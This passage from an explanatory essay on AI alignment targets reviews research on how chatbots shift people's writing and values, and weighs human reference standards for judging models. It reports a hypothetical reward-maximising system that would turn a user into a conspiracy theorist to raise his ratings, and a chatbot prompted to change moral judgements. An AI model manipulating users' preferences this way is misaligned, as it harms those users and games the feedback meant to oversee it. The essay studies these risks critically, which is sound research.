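The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let a chatbot write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. This self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 28 lighter users wrote essays similar in content to those of the group without AI. If it did, the lighter users' share of neutral essays would have been about two thirds lower than that group's. A fairer estimate would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If the lighter users were neutral as often as the group without AI, neutral essays would be about 34 percent more common among people with access, and a sample of 100 might be too small to detect that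 increase.

The experiment also covered only one question, and another language model judged whether each essay was neutral. Most importantly, it measured what people submitted with a model's help, not what they believed or would later write alone. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI. In a human reference sample, such essays would count as undisclosed AI use rather than uptake, but they would still make human writing look more hedged.

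The same researchers found changes in meaning when models edited the 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. People's own revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' edits were larger and tended to push the essays the same way, often toward support for the technology. One student had argued that America might not be ready for the cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude model asked only to fix the grammar reversed the comparison but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

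Such reversals may not be typical of light editing. Grammar edits changed the essays' measured meaning at most about a fifth as much as the edits that the researchers call minimal, and the published prompt for those minimal edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Models also mostly preserved meaning in Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment. That result and the reversals can both be right, because a similarity score mainly reflects what a text is about and may hardly change when an edit reverses one comparison.

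In professional writing, AI text can also reflect different standards from human text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review that Pangram classed as human and one that it classed as AI. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13) and were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviews were 58 percent more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. A model trained to judge papers as these reviews did would therefore learn some of an earlier model's priorities, because some of the reviews were AI-written.

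Rahman and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their values. For the second of three dilemmas, some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any value. Even so, the people who chatted gave more weight to personal interests, relative to their relations with others, than the control group did, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

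The participants' advice kept words and ideas from their own chats, but neither their values nor their advice became detectably more alike. The experiment shows that a chatbot can affect people's priorities without trying to persuade them, but the effect was brief.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements affected those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. To detect such effects, researchers need to test people alone before and after they use a model. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses this design, with 124 participants and 20 moral dilemmas.

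Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models. When the site switched to a newer version of a model, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to decline. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. People can also change what they ask a chatbot about without changing their beliefs.

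*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that models risk standardising people's reasoning as well as their language. The evidence makes this a reasonable concern, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary chatbot use has a lasting effect on people's values.

### Choosing what to compare the model with

The new chatbot hedges on 50 percent of questions. Its distance from the target depends on which human figure in this table is used as the target. The last two human figures are invented for illustration.

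| Reference | Share of hedged conclusions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in 2026 | 35% | 15 points |
| People in 2021 | 20% | 30 points |
| Estimate for people in 2026 without AI influence | 25% | 25 points |
| Questions that the evidence really leaves open | 30% | 20 points |

If the alignment target is how people behave now, the developer gets credit for any influence the model has had on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with an invented user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

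A model can't influence a frozen reference, such as a sample of human answers from 2021, so any reduction in the gap between the two must come from a change in the model. The sample is also cheap to reuse, and other researchers can check the result. This is the best available reference for a claim that a model has become more human-like over time.

A sample of human behaviour from 2021 is a worse guide to how a model should behave. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences that a user, Charlie, had when he started. If he approved of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same argument about society, warning that widely used assistants with a fixed target could tie people to values that are becoming obsolete.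 Suppose that people now have good reasons to hedge 35 percent of the time, but a model matches the 2021 figure of 20 percent. If people give the model's behaviour a weight of 0.2, their hedging falls to 32 percent. A sample from 2021 also contains no opinions about later events.

**An estimate of people without AI influence** allows for changes that would have happened anyway. In the table, people would have gone from 20 to 25 percent without AI, so only the other 10 points count as its influence. Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar target based on how a person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* proposes a version for writing assistants, which should produce the text the person would have written with enough time and effort. Researchers can test this with the student essays from 2021.

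Nobody can observe what would have happened to a whole population without AI. Researchers can extend earlier trends, but the estimate becomes less certain every year. People who still avoid AI are an imperfect comparison because they differ from everyone else in other ways. If the 25 percent estimate could be off by 7 points in either direction, the gap could be anywhere from 18 to 32 points.

Removing AI's influence from the reference also removes its benefits. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which long conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. A reference without AI influence would restore those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that this kind of target excludes the benefit of AI helping people improve their own preferences.

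Developers can also judge a chatbot's answers by how good they are rather than by how closely they resemble human answers. In the hedging example, experts might judge that the evidence leaves 30 of 100 questions open. A chatbot that hedges on 50 must then be hedging unnecessarily on at least 20. People in 2021 hedged on only 20 questions, so they were too confident on at least ten, and a model that copied them would be too. Unlike a human average, the experts' standard shows which answers need to change.

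In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. On this view, a model that advises night-shift workers should give safe advice about sleep, whether or not it sounds like the nurse or her colleagues.

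The main objection to a standard is that somebody has to choose it. Carroll and colleagues point out that picking one set of preferences as correct requires a moral judgement, and that a system can still push people away from those preferences. Großmann says a similar proposal, to use principles that come from a fair process, only replaces the difficulty of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. The people who negotiate the principles may also have formed their views with a chatbot's help. But a standard comes with reasons that people can examine wherever they first heard them, and they can't examine an average in the same way.

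Defenders of present-day human behaviour as a target can reply that language and values have always changed with technology. Printing helped standardise spelling, and nobody thinks people should have kept their earlier spellings to avoid its influence. Großmann notes that many once-common views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech are no longer acceptable. People in 2021 had no special authority, and their habits came partly from television, search engines and social media.

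This is a strong argument against treating 2021 as an ideal, but it doesn't make a shrinking gap evidence of a better model. A developer with a resemblance target judges a model partly by comparing it with people the model has influenced, whereas printers did not judge their books by how closely readers' spelling matched them. One company's training decision can also affect a great many people at once. A resemblance score doesn't measure who caused a change or, separately, whether the change is welcome.

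Some researchers would set limits on the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should mean governing how AI shapes preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which permits an influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no system, judged by their original preferences and by any the system might give them. Bob's conversion fails this test because his original self objects. But the test can rule out everything except doing nothing. All eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either permit some harmful influence or are too cautious to be useful.

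The right reference therefore depends on what the model is for. A model that simulates survey respondents in 2026 should match people in 2026, including any habits they have picked up from AI, as long as people gave the answers themselves. An assistant needs standards for accuracy, safety and honesty that don't depend on how people currently write. In both cases, developers should keep the 2021 answers and run old and new versions of the model on the same questions, to tell whether a smaller gap between model and human answers came from a change in the model or in people.
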